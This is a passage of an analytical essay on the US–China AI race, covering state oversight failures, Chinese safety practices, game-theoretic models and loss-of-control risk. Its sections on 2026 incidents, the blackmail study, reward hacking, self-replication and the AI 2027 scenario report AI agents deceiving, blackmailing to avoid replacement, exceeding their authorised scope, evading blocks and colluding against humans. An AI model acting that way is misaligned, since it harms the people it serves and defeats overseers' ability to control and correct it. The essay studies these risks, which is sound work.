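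### Would leaders hear about problems?

China's nuclear programme succeeded, but it wasn't always careful. In October 1966, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across several hundred miles of its own territory to check that the two worked together. The test succeeded, but an accident could have killed a great many people.

The leaders at least knew what they were risking in 1966, but they might not in an AI programme. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model behaves well only when it can tell that people are testing it. She tells her director, who has promised the model by December and calls the problem minor. A ministry official whose promotion depends on the same deadline leaves it out of his report. Xi then reads that the model passed its tests and doesn't learn of the problem, even though nobody has told an outright lie.

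Something similar happened in China during the Great Leap Forward, with much higher stakes than a late product. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests because their superiors wanted large ones. The state based its share of the grain on the inflated figures, which helped cause the famine.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace explain in "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, why AI could make this worse. All governments need to know when their policies are failing. Democracies find out from elections, journalists and open opposition, while autocrats suppress much of this and frighten their subordinates into silence. People who fear the government are also careful about what they write and do, so an autocrat who uses AI to learn what they won't tell him is analysing misleading data from the start. Officials then act on the AI's conclusions, and their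 actions produce new data that seem to confirm those conclusions, so the leader becomes more confident without becoming better informed.

Their essay is about AI as a tool of government and doesn't show that autocracies build less reliable AI, but much of its argument also applies to AI development. The social simulator in Wuhan, which could let officials try out policies without asking real people, is the kind of tool they worry about. A programme that used its own models to check the next ones could fall into a similar loop if nobody outside the programme was free to repeat the tests.

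A single chain of command also removes the people who gain from finding faults. The Cyberspace Administration reportedly started investigating DeepSeek only after Anthropic, a foreign rival, had accused it. If DeepSeek and Moonshot belonged to the same programme, neither would benefit from embarrassing the other. An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*, on the HSMC affair, says that local governments that discover fraud in such projects absorb the losses "and stop talking about it". Anyone could see that HSMC had no chips to sell, whereas a dangerous model might seem successful until something went wrong.

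A centralised state has the advantage of being able to stop things quickly, as China did at the start of the Covid pandemic. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. On 23 January the government shut down the whole city of 11 million people, which few democracies could have done. Beijing could presumably switch off a data centre at least as fast, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a Chinese standards body has published guidelines for AI emergencies. But the lockdown came almost three weeks after police silenced Li. An official with the power to stop an AI programme also needs accurate information about it, and might be reluctant to act if he had staked his reputation on the programme.

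### What Chinese developers do about severe risks

A state-led programme would inherit its staff and habits from today's Chinese companies, so its reliability would depend partly on their safety work. Many Western developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test and control its most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The risks covered are usually dangerous autonomous behaviour and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes Naver, a South Korean company, but no developer from mainland China. It predates DeepSeek's conditions for releasing models, published in December 2026, which might qualify.

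The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published its own framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It also released the results of its risk tests. Companies have been slower. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that made safety promises at a summit in Seoul had kept them, though it called compliance "patchy" worldwide.

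The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the companies. These are some of the grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), where "existential safety" means preparing for systems that could escape human control:

| Developer | Country | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | D+ |
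| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |

The best American companies score clearly higher than the Chinese ones, but xAI scores lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba. No company scores above D+ on existential safety. Companies get better grades for publishing what they do, so the grades may be unfair to a company that tests carefully in private. The grades also came out before DeepSeek's December policy.

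Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference in July, offers a less flattering explanation than privacy. It concludes that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as research worth doing for its own sake. Several people at the conference argued that American chip controls make this worse, because laboratories with little compute have less to spare for testing. The argument is convenient for them, but plausible. If it is right, pooling chips would make careful testing easier, unless the programme's managers used them all for training.

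Concordia AI released its latest survey, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, in July. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance has set up a safety department, and Moonshot has acted to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Concordia's own tests of frontier models are less encouraging. Early this year it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

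### What the government asks for

Chinese regulators have thought about loss of control. The national cybersecurity standards committee made preventing it a principle of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the September 2025 document that warned of sudden leaps in intelligence. The framework also warned that criminals could build malicious models from open ones, but in response it suggested only more assessment of how security flaws spread from open models, which a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary calls "unsatisfying". Version 3.0, which warned about models that resist being switched off, followed this September.

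These frameworks are guidance, and officials have mostly had other priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Asia Society found that regulators were still mainly concerned with political content and information security. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so the two concerns are easy to confuse. China Media Project argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety would be "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

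The most worrying gap, described by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, is that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she says the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". The system therefore relies on people to report bad news to officials, which people in an autocracy have strong reasons to avoid.

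*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a better division of labour, in which governments set the limits, companies build safety into their models, and academics supply independent methods and evidence. A state-led programme would weaken this arrangement, because the government would be judging its own work and would employ many of the academics who might otherwise criticise it.

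### Would an American programme be any better?

An American state-led programme would be more likely to deliver, mainly because it would start with the best models and about 16 times as much compute. The United States also has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb in about three years for $2 billion. But an American programme would also lose time and staff in merging the AI companies. Shareholders could sue, and Musk and Altman, who are rivals, would have to work together. If the project were secret, it would also have to do without any of America's many Chinese-born researchers who did not get security clearances.

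America's government isn't obviously better prepared than China's to judge whether a model is safe. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies with some relevant expertise and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding on their release. An executive order in June began setting up a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. Chinese agencies have a similar problem.

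Warnings go unheeded in democracies as well. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Unlike after the HSMC affair, a commission then questioned the engineers and managers in public, and the physicist Richard Feynman dropped a piece of the seal material into iced water on television to show what had gone wrong.

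Congress, the courts and the press would give an American AI programme more outside critics than a Chinese one, but secrecy would remove many of them. Few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for. Its scientists had joined largely because they feared a German bomb, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wasn't close to building one, only the physicist Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience. An American government that wanted a more careful programme than China's would have to let outsiders test the models and publish their findings, even if that meant less secrecy.

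## Could a powerful AI turn against the state or company that built it?

A powerful AI could turn against whoever built it, because developers can't yet choose a model's aims directly or reliably check what they are. No AI has permanently escaped human control, and nobody knows how likely a permanent escape is. But in 2026 several American models broke into computers that their developers hadn't meant them to touch, and a government's power over those companies probably wouldn't have prevented the break-ins.

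### How it could happen

Suppose a company wants a model to write good software, and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests. A capable model may find a way to pass without writing a good program, such as tampering with the tests. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, cites a real example. During one training run at OpenAI, a model cheated the system that graded it, and the researchers caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning.

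Developers can fix cheating they notice. Rendall and colleagues describe a harder problem, which is that training rewards what a model does, whatever its reasons. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims for high scores will behave identically as long as helping people earns high scores. The difference appears only in a new situation where the two aims conflict, and by then the company may have deployed the model.

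A model with a long-term aim would also have reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and avoid correction, since these help with almost any aim. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system, Agent-4, picks up ordinary drives from its training, such as writing code that works, using compute efficiently and gaining knowledge. Single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being switched off, which happens all the time, but hundreds of thousands of copies work together as a group that protects itself and expands.

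This is the most disputed part of the argument. Training might give an AI only a jumble of habits and no lasting aim. Some philosophers also think a superintelligence might work out the right values for itself, although Rendall and colleagues reply that it could recognise those values and still not act on them. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it "hard to be extremely confident" either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. 40% of AI researchers surveyed that year thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Researchers have a poor record of predicting dates, but this evidently isn't a fringe worry among them.

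A company might not catch such a model in testing, because the best models can often recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When Anthropic asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it decided it was being tested. Anthropic had written the story to leave the model few other options, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The gap between 55% and 6.5% does suggest that a model can pass a safety test because it has recognised the test.

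None of this would matter much if people gave the model no power. But a model is more useful if it can send emails, change software and spend money, and more useful still if nobody has to approve each step. A cautious company would wait to grant these powers until it understood the model better, but it could then lose its lead to a rival that was two months behind and didn't wait. Rendall and colleagues quote three writers on AI strategy, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

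Switching off a misbehaving system works well with today's models, but a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, talk people into leaving it on, or steal secrets to bargain with. Rendall and colleagues note that fear on both sides might make things worse. People who expected the system to resist would want to switch it off early, and a system that expected this would have a reason to act first. A government might also become unable to manage without the system, much as it couldn't now switch off its banks' computers for a month.

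### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident so far took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) could hack. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

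METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's scoring worked, which is a much less sinister motive than wanting to be free of OpenAI. But it closely fits the argument about rewards, since the agents pursued a score by means that nobody intended and then hid what they had done. OpenAI was also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

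The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July are weaker evidence of disobedience. Claude had been wrongly told that it was offline, so it may have mistaken the real companies for part of the exercise. But the break-ins went back to April, so Anthropic took months to find out what its own models had done. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one model, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

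In September, Britain's AISI described tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, The Next Web reported. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and customers use Astra with the safeguards on. Still, the comparison is discouraging for anyone who hopes that more capable models will naturally behave better.

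Later that month OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also paused some of its work after an agent in training got round a block on internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot.

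The shelving is evidence that competition doesn't always make companies press ahead. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and no rival was about to put it out of business. The shelving kept the model from customers, but that doesn't by itself stop a company's own staff from using it.

As far as anyone can tell, these models' goals lasted only about as long as their tasks. No incident led to a lasting escape. People who believe in the danger would expect to see roughly this before a real loss of control, but sceptics would expect the same from powerful, badly supervised software. The incidents are strong evidence that companies can't keep their models within bounds, but much weaker evidence that a model would ever try to take power. Even so, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, thought they made loss of control an urgent subject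 for American and Chinese officials to discuss.

### Are Chinese models any different?

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes the clearest Chinese case, an AI agent called ROME. During training, Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the researchers' servers. The researchers first took this for an ordinary security problem, then traced it to the agent. ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the project's chips to mining cryptocurrency, though its tasks called for neither.

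The researchers explained that ROME took computing power without permission and made money as a side effect of being trained to use tools freely. Nothing in their account shows that it had a plan for the money, though the behaviour sounds like the start of a takeover. Beijing should worry that the firewall, rather than the people running the experiment, caught the problem.

Tests of other Chinese models have had similar results. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, DeepSeek's R1 tried to blackmail the executive in 79% of runs, almost the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models made a working copy of itself in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for a model from Meta. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools,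 so the result doesn't show that either model would do this unprompted. But a model that can copy itself would be harder to switch off if it ever had a reason to resist.

No Chinese company has reported anything on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. This is only weak evidence that Chinese models are safer, because Chinese developers publish few of their safety tests. We know about the Hugging Face attack because the victim was a separate company that noticed it and disclosed it. If DeepSeek's agents had attacked another part of DeepSeek, outsiders might never have heard about it.

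### Why power over the company isn't enough

Beijing can order a company to make its model obedient, but the order doesn't give the engineers a way to do it. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company writes down the rules it wants its model to follow and trains the model on them. It can't tell from the model's internals whether the model has adopted the rules or only learned to appear as if it had. A ministry that took over such a company would have the same model and the same unreliable tests.

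The power to shut down a laboratory is more useful, but only if officials know something is wrong, and in July OpenAI itself didn't know. A model that behaves well whenever inspectors are present could pass a government inspection the same way it passed the company's tests.

Governments also have reasons to hand over authority to AI. Nationalising a laboratory would free it from investors who want quick profits, but it would still have a foreign rival. A general who believes the other country is about to put AI in charge of its cyber defences has at least as strong a motive as a chief executive to trust his own AI.

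A system that had copied itself to data centres abroad would also be out of reach of the government that built it. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that such an AI might send its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. American intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* fear something similar. A race makes this more plausible, because a government that was losing might be glad to shelter its rival's best system.

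A state can do a lot in advance to limit the damage a disobedient AI could do. It could require outside testing, keep models away from weapons and power grids, and make sure people can still do the work if the state has to turn the AI off. These measures don't make the AI obedient, and all of them slow the country down a little.

### What happens to China in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to work out how this might affect the race. Kokotajlo and colleagues tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people. Their scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

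In mid-2026 China's leader, who has distrusted software companies, decides he can't ignore the race any longer and starts to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best Chinese researchers join a group led by DeepCent. They move to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and over 80% of China's new AI chips go to that site. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, but China has too few chips to catch up.

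By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could expose it, but no single sign is conclusive. DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story then splits into two versions.

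In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 then wins over the committee and most of Washington by giving excellent advice. By now, China's leader has heard his own scientists argue that AI might disobey, and he is frightened. He offers large concessions for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning.

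DeepCent's system, DeepCent-2, is disobedient too. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains control of more factories and robots. In 2029 the two governments celebrate a peace treaty under which both replace their AIs with a jointly designed one. The new AI serves its two predecessors instead of the people who signed the treaty, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

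In the other ending, the Americans slow down and build a system, Safer-4, that does obey them. China's system, DeepCent-2, still doesn't obey its government. In July 2028 it negotiates with Safer-4 and betrays Beijing. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares so little about Earth that it will let the Americans replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. It tells Beijing only about a decoy treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Two years later protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its AI sabotages the attempts, and a bloodless coup brings democratic elections.

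The Chinese government does everything people expect of a state-led programme, yet it loses control of its AI in both endings. This is only a story with an invented outcome, but it is useful because it shows what would have to be true for that to happen.

| What happens in the story | What it assumes | What we know by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China nationalises AI research in mid-2026 | Its leader comes to believe that AGI is close | Chinese AI companies still compete |
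| China steals Agent-2 | American companies can't keep out a foreign state's spies | Nobody has publicly shown a theft like this, though distillation is common |
| AI makes research 50 times faster | Better ideas make up for limited chips | Public test scores have risen steadily, without a sudden jump |
| Agent-4 plots against its makers | Training produces lasting aims, and people can't read the model's reasoning | Models have broken rules to finish tasks but haven't shown long-term plans |
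| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | Fear of China outweighs uncertain evidence | OpenAI shelved a model that it didn't trust |
| The two countries' AIs make a deal | Each can enforce its side without human help | OpenAI's agents worked together, but all on the same test |

The story could still happen if some rows turn out to be wrong. Nationalisation hasn't happened, but a private Chinese company could build a disobedient system just as a state laboratory could, and a theft would only make it happen sooner. The fourth row matters most. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that by 2027 models will reason in a form that people can't read. They acknowledge that if models still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice disobedience much more easily and the story should be more hopeful. Whether companies give up readable reasoning is therefore more worth watching than whether China builds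 a giant laboratory in a nuclear power plant.

The forecasters have since been fairly open about the weaknesses of *AI 2027*. They say that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers at a leading company. A correction in July 2025 pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, the superintelligence that arrives in December 2027 in the story would arrive around mid-2029.

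*AI 2027* got some predictions about right. It has China about six months behind the US in mid-2026, which is close to what most tests found. But the grades so far cover predictions about test scores, and a forecast can be right about those and wrong about whether an AI would betray its makers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, though every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written.

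### Is a dictator easier to win over?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictatorships are especially vulnerable to AI. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that an AI trying to take power in a democracy would have to deal with courts, legislatures, newspapers and many competing politicians. In a dictatorship, it might have to win over only one person, who is probably already suspicious of everyone else.

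Harari imagines a security algorithm that warns a dictator that his defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks permission to strike first. The dictator may die if he ignores the warning, but if he believes it, the algorithm can use him to destroy anyone. Harari's historical model is Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard and controlled what information reached Tiberius after the emperor withdrew to the island of Capri. For a while Sejanus was close to being the real ruler of Rome.

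Others, however, would expect Beijing to act against an AI that was gaining power, much as Tiberius did when he had Sejanus executed in AD 31. The Communist Party has held power since 1949 and is very good at spotting rivals. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. It also humbled Jack Ma when he seemed too independent. It would surely be at least as suspicious of a machine that was gaining influence, and it could cut the power to a data centre without asking a court. Even in *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader is keener to stop than the American president is.

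This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese leaders would knowingly hand over power, but it is less reassuring about an AI that gained influence by being useful. Investigators could look for He Weidong's allies and ambitions, but an AI would seem like a tool, and they might well be using it to find disloyal generals. Each purge also leaves a ruler with fewer people who could tell him the AI was misleading him. A leader who had come to depend on the AI would lose a great deal by switching it off, and officials who wanted him to do so would have to say he had been fooled.

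More people can object in a democracy, but only if they know what is happening. In the AI 2027 scenario, a whistleblower at OpenBrain, an American company, tells the New York Times about Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause, but the decision still belongs to a committee of ten, six of whom vote to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 then needs to persuade few people beyond that committee, the president and some senior officials, all of whom already want to beat China. If an American programme were as secret as the Manhattan Project, an AI could capture it almost as easily as a dictatorship.

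Harari is probably right that the number of people an AI has to fool matters a great deal. China is at a disadvantage because its political system always keeps that number small. The United States could lose most of its advantage if it also made that number small in order to win the race. In either country, leaders would be safer with advisers who didn't get their information from the AI and who could give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs.

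### What if the AI obeys too well?

If engineers build a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner tells it, whoever gives the orders could do things that no ruler could do before.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and sometimes they don't get it. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army groups, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. The party put him in prison and found other commanders, so his refusal didn't stop the crackdown. In Moscow in August 1991, though, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Drones and police robots run by a perfectly obedient AI would not refuse. A ruler who had them would have less reason to care what soldiers, officials or taxpayers thought.

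American writing on the race usually presents AI-enabled repression as a danger from China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon let governments such as China's repress their citizens "at unprecedented scale", and argues that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead. Anthropic sells American AI and would benefit from that policy, but the worry is reasonable. China already has the cameras but lacks enough trustworthy people to watch everyone, and an AI could do that work.

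Rendall and colleagues point out that an American AI monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to him. A company executive could secretly train a model to serve him, then sell it to the government and the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself.

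The happier ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. The committee that controls Safer-4 includes the president and several of his allies but few supporters of his opponents. Before the 2028 election, enough members vote to keep the contest fair, so both candidates get the same help from the AI. American democracy survives because of a private decision by a few people. Afterwards, everyone else is richer but has much less power than the small group that controls the AI.

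Some precautions against a disobedient AI would make it easier for the people who control it to seize power. If only ten trusted people have access to a system, there is less chance that spies will steal it or that careless staff will let it escape, but those ten people become enormously powerful. Similarly, a totally obedient AI is less likely to turn against its owner, but it would also help an owner who ordered it to seize power. A better compromise might be a model that always lets people correct it or switch it off but refuses to help anyone seize power illegally. Nobody has shown that engineers can reliably build in this refusal without giving the model a general habit of overruling people.

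Chinese leaders may worry about whom an obedient AI would obey. It could be Xi, the Politburo's inner circle, the army or the engineers who trained it, and whoever controlled it would no longer need the others. Leaders who think about this have a selfish reason to want limits on the most powerful systems, even if they don't believe a machine could ever rebel. However, anyone who expects to be giving the orders would benefit from continuing to develop them.

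## Can either country slow down alone?

The United States could probably slow down alone by a few months and still lead. It couldn't keep its lead if it slowed down by years, which is how long some forecasters think it would take to make superintelligence safe. China has no lead to lose, but if it slowed down alone, American companies would carry on, so the danger from the most advanced systems would change much less than if the United States slowed down.

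### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why two countries might race even if both would rather not. Suppose each government either races for superintelligence or holds back. W is the value of winning, C is the value to each country if both hold back, and L is the value of losing control of the AI, which is a large negative number. If only one country races, p is the chance that it loses control.

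When its rival holds back, a government gets C by holding back too. If it races, it gets W with probability 1 − p and L with probability p. Racing pays only if

(1 − p)W + pL > C, which means p < (W − C)/(W − L).

If, to use invented numbers, W = 10, C = 7 and L = −20, the threshold is 3/30, or 10%. A government that puts the risk at 5% expects 8.5 from racing, which is more than the 7 it expects from holding back, so it races. A government that puts the risk at 15% expects only 5.5 from racing, so it holds back.

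That covers a rival that holds back. For a rival that races, the example needs a few more assumptions. Say a country gets 0 if it holds back and its rival wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but the chance that somebody loses control doubles because both are in a hurry. A loss of control costs both countries 20, whoever caused it. One country's expected results are then:

| Risk p if one country races | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
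|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 8.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 15% | 7 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 20% | 7 | 4 | −5 | −4 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (8.5 instead of 7) or races (2.5 instead of −1). Both therefore race and get 2.5 each, though each would get 7 if both held back. Even if they promised to hold back, both would be tempted to cheat.

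At 15%, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Neither government now wants to race if its rival holds back, but each will race if it expects its rival to, because −2.5 is better than −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing course alone. Two governments could both want restraint and still race because neither trusts the other.

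At 20% it is better to hold back whatever the rival does. With these numbers, this is true once the risk passes about 17%.

The threshold depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter once China pulled away, W is much higher than 10. Raising it to 20 raises the threshold from 10% to about a third. If Furman is right that better models are like faster cars, W might be 8, and even a 4% risk would be too much.

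The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore no reason to race if China is really holding back, but it matters a great deal if Washington isn't sure that it is. If losing is worth −10 instead of 0, mutual racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 33%, up from 17%. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the same preference.

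Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. If Trump thinks p is close to zero and Xi thinks it is 15%, Trump will race, and Xi will race because he expects Trump to. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar model in which the trailing country stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut.

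The example makes holding back alone look harder than it is, because it gives each government a single choice, while real governments can change course every month. A country that holds back for a month and sees its rival racing can start again, having lost that month. The example also treats the two countries as equals, though one is ahead.

### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build a powerful AI in which some teams can have a lead over others. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its s. Enmity between teams, e, also ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory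 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, and both know that one leads by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and e measures the enmity between the teams from 0 to 1. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will accept defeat only if s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls by half, it can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

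The leader can therefore become safer by getting further ahead or by making its rival less afraid of losing. Adding more teams can also increase the danger.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is just ahead or just behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Rankings that show two countries nearly level could therefore make both less careful. The finding doesn't count against inspections under an agreement, because their purpose is to show that the other side is holding back.

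The model assumes that the race has a definite finish and that one team wins everything. If there is no finish, a small lead matters less, and so does this result.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the best-known case for using the American lead to improve safety. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI companies had begun using AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

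Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

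He proposed three steps:

- AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to how fast AI advances.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is harder because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wants an exemption. For the third step, he describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

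Amodei thinks that until there is an agreement with China, the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Qian quotes his warning that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his methods include limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

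This follows the logic of the Armstrong model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. But the same measures may increase enmity. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's proposal was meant "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Americans who want to slow down for safety and those who want to hold China back would both support chip controls, so Beijing can't easily tell them apart. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing, by The New Indian Express's count.

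On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development and set a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

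### How much time would the lead buy?

The American lead is too short for the US to slow down alone, by Amodei's reasoning. He wants a lead of a year or two, and most tests put it at about six or seven months.

Lifland (2026), one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even two years would be too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help. If he is right, America could not plausibly build a large enough lead and would need an agreement with China.

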